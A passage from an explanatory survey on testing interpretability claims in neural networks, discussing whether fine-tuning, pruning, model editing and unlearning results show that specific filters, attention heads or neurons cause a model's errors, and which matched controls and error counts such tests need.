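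Wang and Sato also compared the rankings on PACS, a collection of 9,991 images in seven classes, divided into photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained a ResNet-18 on three of these styles at a time and tested it on the fourth. Peaks over threshold clearly beat parameter saliency when the unfamiliar style was cartoons or sketches, but the two performed similarly for art and photographs. Art and photographs have similar features, while cartoons and sketches differ from the other styles, so the results fit the idea that the ranking matters more when the network's features are inadequate.

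The other experiment used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, snow, pixelation and contrast changes to ImageNet pictures. The methods performed about equally well on it. Wang and Sato again attribute this to the good features of a network trained on ImageNet.

### Choosing where to run the test

The best block of layers to fine-tune depended on how the new images differed from the training images in experiments by Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), reported in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on one set of images, fine-tuned one block at a time on a small set of a different kind, and measured accuracy on new images of that kind. Tuning the first block worked best for noisy or blurred images, and beat tuning the whole network by almost 3% on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Tuning a middle block worked best when the classes stayed the same but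 included new types of things, such as different vegetables. Tuning the last layer worked best when only the relation between features and labels had changed.

Lee and colleagues also found this pattern with a vision transformer on two less artificial datasets. Camelyon17 contains medical images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land from different regions and years. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after tuning different parts of the network.

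| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Tuning the first layer worked best for the medical images, while tuning the last three layers did little. The results were reversed for the satellite images, where tuning the last three layers helped most and tuning the first was nearly useless. Always tuning early layers or always tuning late ones would therefore not have worked for both.

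The result for corrupted pictures seems to conflict with Wang and Sato's on ImageNet-C. If the early layers are the right place to fix corruption, peaks over threshold should have had an advantage there, since it picks many more early filters than parameter saliency does. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues tested on images that the network hadn't seen during fine-tuning, whereas Wang and Sato recorded the result for the image that supplied the gradient. Almost any part of a network can be adjusted to suit one image, but an adjustment in the wrong place is less likely to help with other images. For the same reason, the digit experiment would be more convincing if it included a check that the adjustment transfers to other images.

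A gradient-based choice of layers is also worth testing against the alternatives. In an earlier version of *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) had claimed that gradients on misclassified images could be used to select which layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to retrain. Pasichnyk then divided the network into seven groups of layers and retrained all 35 possible combinations of three. The combination chosen by gradients came 11th, and a random choice would do at least that well 31% of the time, so Pasichnyk withdrew the claim.

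The ranking had some value. Combinations that included its top group removed a net 6.2 errors on average, while those without it added 1.4. The lowest-ranked groups also predicted the worst outcomes, which added 13 to 20 errors. Pasichnyk concludes that the gradients are better at showing which layers to avoid than which to repair. The test covered whole groups of layers in one small network, so it provides little evidence about individual filters. However, a comparison with only a few alternatives could easily have missed the problem.

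There are too many possible sets of 25 filters to test them all, but an analyst can easily take the 25 filters with the largest gradients from each of ResNet-50's five groups and compare these five sets with the 25 top-ranked filters. If the set from one group does as well as the top-ranked set on nearly every image, the setting is too easy to show whether the ranking has identified the filters that cause the errors.

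A better design uses at least two settings whose fixes belong at opposite ends of the network. Blurred pictures are a reasonable choice for the early end. For the late end, Lee and colleagues reversed the ten labels of CIFAR-10, so that class 0 became class 9 and class 1 became class 8. Reordering the outputs of the last layer undoes this exactly. That layer isn't convolutional, so a ranking of filters can't include it, but late filters should still be more useful than early ones. If the ranking depends on the actual problem, the top filters should be mostly early ones for the blurred pictures and mostly late ones for the reversed labels. In both settings, fine-tuning those filters should correct images that the analyst didn't use for the update.

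## What a fine-tuning result can and cannot show

A correction in the fine-tuning test supports the claim that the named filters have leverage, meaning that a small change to them is enough to correct the error. If equally long steps on random filters correct fewer errors, the named filters have more leverage than the random ones. Neither result shows that the named filters' weights were wrong, or that these filters had pushed the network towards the wrong answer.

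### Fixing an error without repairing its cause

We can also use the toy model of contribution and leverage to distinguish leverage from defects. In that model, the wrong answer's lead was $w_A h_A + w_B h_B$, or 3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 4. Suppose this is the lead of "killer whale" on the shark photograph, and that the network worked properly when $w_A$ was −2, until somebody changed it to 3. Component A is then defective and B is sound. Suppose also that a photograph of a real killer whale has the signals $h_A=0$ and $h_B=10$. The table shows the lead of "killer whale" before and after a fine-tuning step of length 0.5 on each component.

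| Network | $w_A$ | $w_B$ | Shark photograph | Whale photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 0.1 | −1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| Damaged | 3 | 0.1 | 4 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| After a step on A | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| After a step on B | 3 | −0.4 | −1 (right) | −4 (wrong) |

The step on B corrects the shark photograph and the step on A doesn't, because B receives a signal ten times as strong. The test therefore wrongly identifies B as the cause, although A is the damaged component. The change to B also causes an error on the whale photograph, which restoring A would not have done, but an analyst who checked only the shark photograph would miss this error.

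Leverage also depends on the choice of loss. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) study unlearning, which means training a language model to forget certain facts while keeping its other abilities. They ranked groups of weights by how useful it would be to change them, once for each of two common unlearning losses. The two resulting selections were the same size but shared only about a quarter of their groups. The facts and the models were the same both times, so the difference can't come from where the models store the facts.

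### The head start from large gradients

Even when the named and random filters move equally far, the set with the larger gradients has a head start. A step of length $r$ straight down the gradient changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L\approx-r\,\lVert g_S\rVert$$

and no other short step of the same length on the same weights does better. If the named filters have a gradient of length 3, the random filters have one of length 1, and $r$ is 0.1, the loss falls by 0.3 for the named filters and by 0.1 for the random ones. The analyst can work this out before changing a single weight.

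That predictable difference can decide whether the label changes. Suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a confidence of 0.40, a loss of 0.92. Reducing the loss by 0.3 raises the confidence to 0.54 and corrects the label, while reducing it by 0.1 raises the confidence only to 0.44. For a ranking by raw gradient size, a better result on the image used for the update mostly confirms that the step was short enough for the estimate to hold.

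Parameter saliency ranks filters by comparing each one's gradient with its usual size, so a filter can rank high even if changing it would lower the loss only a little. In the earlier example of standardising, filter 2 outranked filter 1 although its gradient on the image was about a ninth as large. If the two filters have the same number of weights, a step of fixed length on filter 2 would lower the loss by only about a ninth as much.

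Some of the link between a filter's score and its leverage remains after standardising. A filter scores highly only if its gradient is well above its own average, so among filters with similar averages and spreads, those with the largest gradients still rank first. The score also averages over a filter's weights, while leverage depends on the gradient's total length. If all $n$ weights in a filter have gradients of size $a$, the length is $a\sqrt n$. A late filter with 4,608 weights then has 5.6 times the gradient length of a first-layer filter with 147 weights and the same average. Parameter saliency picks mostly late filters, so their larger number of weights may restore part of the advantage that standardising removes, although early filters tend to have larger average gradients.

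An analyst can measure the head start by comparing the gradient length of the named set with those of many random sets. If the named set's gradient is twice as long and the loss falls twice as far, gradient size explains the whole result, which then gives no further support for the ranking. This would also fit Wang and Sato's finding that taking the largest gradients in the last layer group beat both rankings on ImageNet.

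Qian and colleagues openly use the same kind of estimate to choose which weights to change. They compute the step that an unlearning loss would produce and, for each group of weights, predict its effect on four kinds of text: facts to forget, facts to keep, other abilities to protect, and neutral material. Each group's score is the predicted forgetting minus the larger of the predicted harms to the kept facts and the protected abilities, divided by the predicted effect on the neutral material. A ranking designed to do well in a fine-tuning test might look much like this one, and it involves no claim about where the model stores anything.

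### Which neighbours can improve

Correcting other images is harder to predict, which is why Levin and colleagues gave it more weight. Consider their beagles and basset hounds, and let $d$ be the gradient of "beagle"'s lead over "basset hound" on the image used for the update, counting only the updated weights. Let $d'$ be the same gradient on a neighbour. If the network divides its confidence between the two breeds and makes the same mistake on both images, the neighbour's loss changes by about

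$$\Delta L'\approx-\eta\,(1-p)(1-p')\,d\cdot d'$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $p$ and $p'$ are the confidences in the true class on the two images. If the neighbour has the reverse mistake, the minus sign becomes a plus. So when $d$ and $d'$ point in similar directions, one step helps the neighbours that share the mistake and harms those with the opposite one.

A step can help both kinds only if $d$ and $d'$ point in opposite directions when the mistakes are opposite. This could happen if the updated weights depend on a feature that is positive for one breed and negative for the other, such as whether the legs are longer or shorter than average. Giving that feature more weight would make the network better at telling the breeds apart. But many of the neighbours Levin and colleagues found were photographs taken from above or with the legs out of view, which show little about leg length.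 A general shift towards one breed seems more likely in those cases.

The two averages that Levin and colleagues report for the ten neighbours can't distinguish these possibilities. One average is the share of neighbours that the update corrects. All the neighbours start out misclassified, so a neighbour that the update pushes further from the right answer counts the same as one that doesn't move. If five neighbours share the original mistake and five have its reverse, an update that corrects two of the first five and worsens all the others scores 20%.

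The other average, the change in true-class confidence, includes harm to individual neighbours, but gains on other neighbours can hide it. The averages do show that the update affects more than one photograph, and that it helps these neighbours more than an equally long step on random filters would.

Choosing neighbours by their signed gradients would remove the reverse mistakes, but it would also favour images that the first-order estimate predicts will improve. Choosing them by their true and predicted classes avoids both problems.

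### When training makes random components work

How much the choice of components matters also depends on how good the edit is. Wang and Veitch (2025) show this with a language model's truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started from Inference-Time Intervention, a method by Li and colleagues that changes the outputs of a few attention heads while a model writes its answer. The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

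The original edit adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average on truthful ones. Wang and Veitch measured success by multiplying a score for truthfulness by a score for informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by avoiding the question. They compared the 16 named heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The named heads did far better, with a p-value of $1.6\times10^{-8}$, while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most readers would take this as strong evidence that the 16 named heads are special.

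Wang and Veitch instead suspected a problem with the edit. The probes and the edit vectors both come from the same head outputs, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector. The edit could then fail even if the head was as suitable as any other. To test this, they replaced the fixed vectors with ones trained by a form of preference training, which raises the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones, and edited only the chosen heads. For comparison, they also trained all the heads together, which worked much better than the simple edit.

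With trained edits, the 16 named heads did about as well as all 1,024. Random heads often did as well too, including the sets that had seemed useless under the simple edit. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 heads at random and trained an edit on each one separately. Five of the 24 matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had a particularly accurate probe. This small sample suggests that between about 70 and 430 of the model's heads would each be enough alone.

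In the single-head result, the trained edit writes its vector only through the chosen head, but its strength on each token depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. The other 31 heads could therefore supply the information about when to intervene, while the chosen head only passes the edit to later layers. Wang and Veitch also trained for two full passes over 6,560 pairs of answers, with a learning rate 20 times higher when editing one head than when editing all of them. That training is a much stronger intervention than one short step on one photograph.

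They conclude that successful edits alone provide "little to no evidence" that a location encodes a behaviour. The experiment justifies this conclusion for claims about encoding or uniqueness, at least for truthfulness in this model. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that the simple edit has more effect when applied to the 16 heads. Those heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rate given answers. But an advantage under one edit may not hold under another, so reports of fine-tuning results should always give the loss, the number of steps and the step size.

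Image classifiers show a similar flexibility when retrained. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, studied pruning for its usual purpose, making networks smaller. They removed a fixed share of the filters from each layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, choosing them at random or by one of several criteria, and retrained what was left. After retraining, networks that had lost 25% to 50% of their filters at random performed as well as networks pruned by the best available methods. One criterion was the filter's gradient size averaged over many images, which is nearly the same quantity parameter saliency uses as each filter's baseline.

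Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the plasticity of the remaining filters, which compensate for the removed ones. Their result shows why final performance after long retraining is a poor way to compare selections of filters. It doesn't show that any diagnosis was wrong, because they didn't study individual mistakes. They recommend also measuring how quickly the model recovers and how much data that takes, although random pruning also did well on those measures. In a fine-tuning test, the analyst could count how many steps tuning each set of filters takes to correct the error.

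### Editing facts away from where they are stored

Perhaps truthfulness has no particular location, in which case it isn't surprising that random heads work. Single facts are a fairer test, because researchers have separate evidence about where a model stores them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

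1. Add noise to the subject's name, such as "Autonomous University of Madrid", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
2. Restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

They then edited one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer, and checked whether edits worked better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. They mainly used ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to a layer's weights. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

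There wasn't much variation left to explain, though, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer they tried except the last. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing because they left more variation for tracing to explain. They used four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, for five tasks, among them erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. Even in a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, it explained only about 3% more.

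Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing and editing may answer different questions, and if so, a successful edit neither confirms nor refutes a claim about storage. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They also compared whole layers, so smaller components could behave differently.

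Tracing might also have misplaced the facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They took two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the whole model on 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors.
2. Choose 10% of the model's value vectors at random. A value vector is the set of weights through which one neuron affects the rest of the network.
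3. Teach the model another 400 questions and answers, changing only those vectors.
4. Make the model unlearn the 400, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

If targeting the right location helps, unlearning in the vectors that hold the knowledge should remove more of it than unlearning in random vectors, for the same loss of other abilities. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of success, with every p-value above 0.3. With one common method on the Llama model, the score for balancing forgetting and retention (higher is better) was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the random ones.

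Unlearning might be too indirect a test, because it trains only on the model's final answers. The researchers therefore also trained each layer to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learned the 400 answers, and the random vectors still did about as well as the correct ones. Five runs per comparison can't prove that the two locations are exactly equal, but any difference is probably small. The size of the region is a bigger limitation, because a tenth of all value vectors leaves a lot of room to compensate, whereas 25 filters are about a thousandth of ResNet-50. The experiment also covers only the layers of neurons, not attention, and knowledge acquired in ordinary training may be less confined.

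Qian and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of the same kind. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts either through its main weights or through LoRA, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. A score for locating the facts distinguished the two cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But editing the weights that stored a fact was the better way to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing LoRA was better for 35 of the 36, including nearly all the facts that the model had learned through its main weights. As in the experiments on GPT-J, some parts of a model are easier to edit regardless of what they store.

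### Evidence that location matters

Other experiments support precise targeting. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that editing methods based on causal tracing don't target facts precisely enough. Their method, FiNE, scores each neuron by multiplying its output by how strongly its outgoing weights promote the words of the current answer, then edits only the highest-scoring neurons. Editing random neurons instead worked less well.

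FiNE's advantage over other methods is mainly that it changes fewer of the model's other answers. In GPT-J, it changed the chosen fact 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.2% for ROME and 99.5% for a related method called MEMIT. On one measure of whether other answers stayed the same, it scored 84.2%, compared with 37.4% for ROME and 53.2% for MEMIT. However, its text was more repetitive than theirs. The methods differ in more than where they edit the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of choosing the right neurons. They do suggest that if location matters, an analyst is more likely to see its effect in what else changes than in whether the edit works.

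The comparison with random neurons holds the editing method fixed, so it is more relevant to the fine-tuning test. But the first-order argument applies here too. FiNE adds a trained vector to each selected neuron's outgoing weights, and the model multiplies that vector by the neuron's output on the prompt. If a selected neuron has an output of 2 and a random one has an output of 0.02, the same vector has 100 times the immediate effect through the selected neuron. Since FiNE's score favours neurons with large outputs, it also favours neurons where the same edit has a larger immediate effect. Random neurons with similarly large outputs would be a better comparison.

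In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) confined their edits to the components involved in looking up a fact. Compared with other methods, this unlearning held up better when the question format changed, had fewer side effects and made it harder to teach the model the unwanted facts again. Such checks would be worth adding to a fine-tuning test, because a correction that merely offsets an error might look perfect when first tested but still fail them.

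The value of targeting also varies with the benchmark. When Qian and colleagues compared selection methods on questions about invented authors, choosing weights at random beat seven of the nine other methods under both unlearning losses. On *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed that fixes in advance where a model stores its facts, random choice came ninth of ten under one loss and last under the other. It isn't clear why knowing the location should matter more on *LACUNA* than it did for Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who had also confined the knowledge to known weights.

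### Locations that change during training

A ranking describes the network before training, and the relevant components may change as its weights do. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and repeatedly identified each task's circuit during training. A circuit is the components and connections that the model relies on for a task. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85% before training. Attention components changed much more than the layers of neurons did.

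They then tested whether the original locations were useful for training. In Mistral-7B, they fine-tuned either the 800 components in the original circuit or 800 random ones, with the same proportion of attention components in both sets. On arithmetic, fine-tuning either set worked better than fine-tuning the whole model, but the identified components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. If they had compared the identified components only with full fine-tuning, the diagnosis would have looked successful, even though the benefit probably came from training fewer weights.

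Chen and colleagues suspected that most reports of successful targeting come from tasks about factual knowledge, which depend on the slower-changing layers of neurons. They compared unlearning biology facts with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. In the table, forgetting is one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention is accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

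| Components updated | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Identified | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The identified components beat the random ones by 0.020 and 0.016 on biology, and by only 0.003 and 0.008 on induction. This fits the explanation, although the advantage is modest even for biology. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, found its new circuit, then started again from the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. This clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic. The result is good evidence that the original locations had gone out of date, but not that the new ones caused any earlier errors, because the researchers selected them from the circuit they found after fine-tuning.

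Updating the selection during training may help less when the selected weights are in layers of neurons. Qian and colleagues selected weights only in such layers, paused unlearning after 160 of 200 steps, and considered replacing up to 10% of the selection. In their main test of this revision, it helped in 6 of 12 runs and made no difference in the other 6. It couldn't make the result worse, because keeping the old selection was always an option. The average gain was 0.16 on a score of about 102.

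The one-step test largely avoids this problem because it computes the ranking and the update from the same weights. Longer fine-tuning keeps changing the weights after the ranking is computed, so a ranking that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. If hundreds of steps on the named components fail to correct an error, the analyst should rank the components again partway through before rejecting the diagnosis.

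## Choosing comparisons and counting errors

In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, fine-tuning the identified components seemed to work until the researchers also tried 800 random ones. Pruning experiments need comparisons just as much, because changing a set of components nearly always has some effect. The analyst has to choose comparison sets that would show the same effect if its cause were something other than the one diagnosed.

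### What each comparison rules out

A matched control is a comparison set that equals the named set in number, layer and any other property that could explain the result. Different comparison sets rule out different explanations:

| Comparison set | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random components, same number | Changing that many components has this effect wherever they are |
| Random components, same number in each layer | Components in those layers have large effects in general |
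| Components in the same layers with equally large weights or outputs | Changing large components does more than changing small ones |
| Components chosen with the same label and gradient by a simpler rule | The information explains the success, and the ranking adds nothing |
| Components that the same method selects from shuffled labels | The method selects influential components whatever the labels |

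Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, used all of these except the simpler rule. The experiment looked for neurons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads pictures and text, uses to recognise emotions such as fear in photographs. For the size comparison, Zhou paired each named neuron with another in the same layer whose average activation was within 10% of its own, or with the nearest available if there was none. For the last comparison, Zhou shuffled the emotion labels and ran the whole selection again. Zhou considers this the strongest control because it tests the selection procedure as well as the neurons it selected. An analyst studying the shark photograph could do something similar by pruning the filters that rank highest for an unrelated photograph. If pruning those filters weakens "killer whale" just as much, the ranking hasn't found anything specific to this mistake.

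Matching random filters by layer is important when testing parameter saliency, because the method favours late filters. Of its top 25 filters in ResNet-50, 18 are in the last layer group, 6 are in the group before it and 1 is elsewhere. Only about 1 in 700 random sets of 25 would include as many from the last group. A layer-matched control would draw the same number of random filters from each of these parts of the network. Neither Levin and colleagues nor Wang and Sato describe matching their random filters this way.

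Disabling different sets of neurons can have very different effects, even when the sets have the same number of neurons in each layer. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) searched Llama-3-8B for neurons involved in choosing the next word's part of speech. Disabling the 5,228 neurons they identified, 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer. The number of neurons and their depth can't explain this gap.

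The result could still come partly from the size of the neurons' values. The method scored each neuron by multiplying its value by an average gradient, which favours neurons with large values. It also began by selecting neurons that strongly affected the predicted word, whatever its part of speech. Removing such neurons would change many predicted words, some to a different part of speech. The method had already produced a good comparison set, the neurons that passed this first stage but failed the later statistical test for a link to particular parts of speech.

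Size alone can explain an effect that looks specific to one channel. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studies channels in a language model whose values are far larger than the rest. When the researchers pushed such a channel's values too high, training pulled them back more strongly than it did for a random channel. But the random channel had much smaller values, so this difference didn't show that training regulated the large channel in particular. The researchers then scaled the 16 largest channels together, so that the overall size of the signal changed by the same amount, and found a similar pull. The pull depended on the size of the whole signal, not on the particular channel.

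Other effects remain under the same comparison. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features from sparse autoencoders, separate models that re-express a network's internal activity as combinations of learned features. Removing features tied to a single token damaged Gemma-2-2B's token scores more than removing other features of similar size at the same positions. The difference held even among the quarter of features with the smallest values, so size doesn't explain it there.

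### Rankings that have seen the right answer

Random filters are also a weak baseline because parameter saliency uses the image and its true label, while a random choice uses neither. To see how much this can matter, suppose ResNet-50 has no defective filters. Zeroing any one filter changes the wrong class's lead by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the effects of zeroing several filters add together.

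Zeroing 25 random filters would then typically move the lead by about 0.05, up or down. If an analyst could see every filter's effect and zeroed the 25 of the 22,720 that lowered the lead most, it would fall by about 0.8, some 16 times as much. This difference would appear even though no particular filter in the network causes the errors.

Parameter saliency uses less information than this analyst does, because it drops the gradient's sign. But the fine-tuning test restores the sign by moving every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so in that test a selection based on the right answer has much the same kind of advantage as the analyst.

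A fairer baseline uses the same information as the ranking, but in a simpler way. For fine-tuning, the analyst could pick the filters with the largest unstandardised gradients. For pruning, the analyst could use the signed estimate of each filter's effect. The last-group rule that beat both rankings in Wang and Sato's ImageNet experiments is a baseline of this kind. A ranking that can't beat such a baseline may still be useful, but its success then shows only that gradients help in choosing where to intervene.

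### How many random sets to draw

One random set may be lucky or unlucky, so analysts should draw several and report how many did as well as the named set. If $k$ of $n$ random sets had an effect at least as large as the named set's, a cautious p-value, which Zhou uses, is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+n}$$

This p-value can never be zero. With 3 random sets, its lowest possible value is 0.25, so the named set beating all three is weak evidence. With 20 random sets, the lowest value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a single random set that does as well as the named one raises it to 0.095.

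Ranks are also safer than averages when a few random sets do exceptional damage. For example, pruning each of 19 random sets might lower a model's accuracy by 1 point, while pruning a twentieth, which happens to include a vital neuron, lowers it by 30, and pruning the named set lowers it by 10. The damage from the named set is then only about 1.2 standard deviations above the random average, although it is greater than the damage from 19 of the 20 random sets.

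Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code. For each of 16 Python constructs, such as the "try" statement, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and compared zeroing them with zeroing 200 random sets of the same size. The random sets' effects had a long tail, so Wilam counted the constructs for which the identified neurons did more damage than the average random set, rather than measuring the difference in standard deviations. At the end of pretraining, the count was 14 of the 16.

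Those random sets rule out only the number of neurons as an explanation. Wilam mapped the neurons of just one construct in detail, the "for" loop, and its named neurons were concentrated among those that also responded to many other constructs. Zeroing them might therefore damage the model's coding in general. Zeroing another construct's neurons would be a good check.

The number of draws matters less for averages over thousands of images, because luck in choosing random filters should mostly cancel out. But a claim about the shark photograph alone would need many random sets for that photograph.

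### Why almost any edit corrects something

Both teams calculated their correction rates only on images that the network had misclassified. (Levin and colleagues also pruned filters for correctly classified images, but for those they reported a fall in confidence.) An edit can fix predictions on misclassified images, but there are no correct predictions to spoil, so this selection effect makes almost any disturbance appear to help.

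A model might misclassify one photograph by a margin of 0.1 and correctly classify another by the same margin. An edit that shifts each margin by 0.2 in a random direction has an even chance of correcting the first label and an even chance of making the second one wrong. A researcher who tested many such pairs, but scored only the photographs that started out wrong, would record a correction rate of about 50% and none of the new errors.

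The selection effect helps explain why pruning random filters also corrected some labels. Wang and Sato offered two other explanations, one of which is that random sets can include highly ranked filters. This probably explains few of the corrections, because a random set of 50 filters contains on average only 0.11 of the 50 top-ranked ones, and about nine in ten such sets contain none.

Their other explanation is that filters set to zero may contribute equally to every class, which evens out the confidences. That could raise confidence in the true class without correcting the label. If confidences of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 become 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23, a true class in second place gains 0.05 but stays second. Pruning can correct the label only if it affects the classes unequally. Random pruning will sometimes do that in the true class's favour. The correction rate includes those cases but leaves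 out any in which a right answer becomes wrong.

Comparing named filters with random ones only partly solves this problem. Both sets benefit from the selection effect, but the named filters disturb the network more, so they should produce more accidental corrections. A fairer comparison would add random filters until they changed the class scores as much as the named ones did, then compare the correction rates.

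*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) does something similar for "keystone neurons", a small set whose removal makes a language model collapse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers had to remove nearly 10% of all neurons at random before accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks. They also tried removing neurons with large weights, and removing random neurons from each type of weight matrix.

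Random edits can look like improvements in language models too. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) zeroed random neurons in Llama-3.2-1B as controls and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 0.95 and 1.04 times the intact model's for two random sets on English text, and 1.06 and 0.95 times for two on Hindi. Looking only at the cases that improved would suggest that zeroing random neurons lowers perplexity by 5%.

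### Counting the errors that an edit introduces

To count an edit's harms as well as its benefits, the analyst must also test images that the network originally got right. A hypothetical case shows how much this can change the result. Of 50,000 images, a network misclassifies 12,000. One edit, applied to the network for all the images, corrects 12% of the errors and breaks 4% of the right answers:

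| Hypothetical edit | Images | Share changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | 12,000 | 12% | 1,440 |
| Right before, wrong after | 38,000 | 4% | 1,520 |

The edit leaves the network with 80 more errors than before, although a test on only the misclassified images would show that it corrected 12% of them. The network has many more right answers than wrong ones, so breaking 3.8% of the right answers is enough to cancel the benefit.

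*CNNPruner* (2020), which describes a tool for shrinking image classifiers, reports such a count. At one stage of pruning, 159 of 3,000 test images changed from wrong to right and 168 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The changes weren't spread evenly across classes. Among pictures of buildings, 40 changed for the worse and 10 for the better, a net loss of 30, while the other five classes together had a net gain of 21.

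The pruning test by Levin and colleagues has no such total. They edited the network separately for each image, so there was no single repaired network whose accuracy they could measure. They did, however, see new errors after fine-tuning.

An analyst could estimate the harm by running every edited network on the same 1,000 correctly classified images. Testing 10,000 edits at one filter count would take 10 million runs, about three times as many as the full pruning test. A smaller random sample of the edits would probably be enough.

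The test images should include the class that the network wrongly predicted. An edit that made a classifier label every image "great white shark" would correct every misclassified shark, and the problem would show up only on images of other classes, such as killer whales. To guard against this, Zhou rejects edits that reduce average accuracy across the classes to below 85% of its original level, or that make the target emotion more than 80% of all predictions.

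Reading some of the model's output is also a useful precaution. In one experiment by Verma and colleagues, replacing the values of certain Hindi neurons with their averages on English text reduced perplexity to 31% of its original level. The model had switched to writing fluent English rather than getting better at Hindi.

### Hallucination neurons re-examined

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues re-examined hallucination neurons using several of these comparisons. *H-Neurons* had reported that a simple classifier could identify a few neurons whose activity reliably indicates when a language model is making something up, and that changing this activity affected the model's behaviour. Cavus and colleagues repeated the work with stricter data, mainly on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right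 or always got wrong. They then trained a sparse classifier, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, and selected the neurons with nonzero weights.

The classifier selected 9 of the model's 348,160 neurons for general trivia questions, 8 for biomedical questions and 4 for questions people had typed into a search engine. It detected hallucinations very well on the biomedical set, fairly well on trivia and only slightly better than chance on the search questions. Cavus and colleagues then applied five checks to test whether these neurons in particular were responsible. The table gives their results for Gemma. Overlap is the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either.

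| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | More than about 30% of the named neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 |
| Stability when resampling the training data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement with a classifier that spreads weight across correlated neurons | Less than 50% of the named neurons rank as highly there | 0 to 25% |
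| Suppression compared with random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons have a similar effect | A larger drop for the named neurons |
| Overlap between question sets | At or near zero | 4, 1 and 0 shared neurons |

The first three results fit together. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a sparse classifier tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, and slightly different data can lead it to keep another. An overlap of 0.47, the result for trivia, means that two selections of ten neurons have only about six in common. (The correlation check covers 22 neurons rather than 21 because Cavus and colleagues used a second trivia run, which selected ten.)

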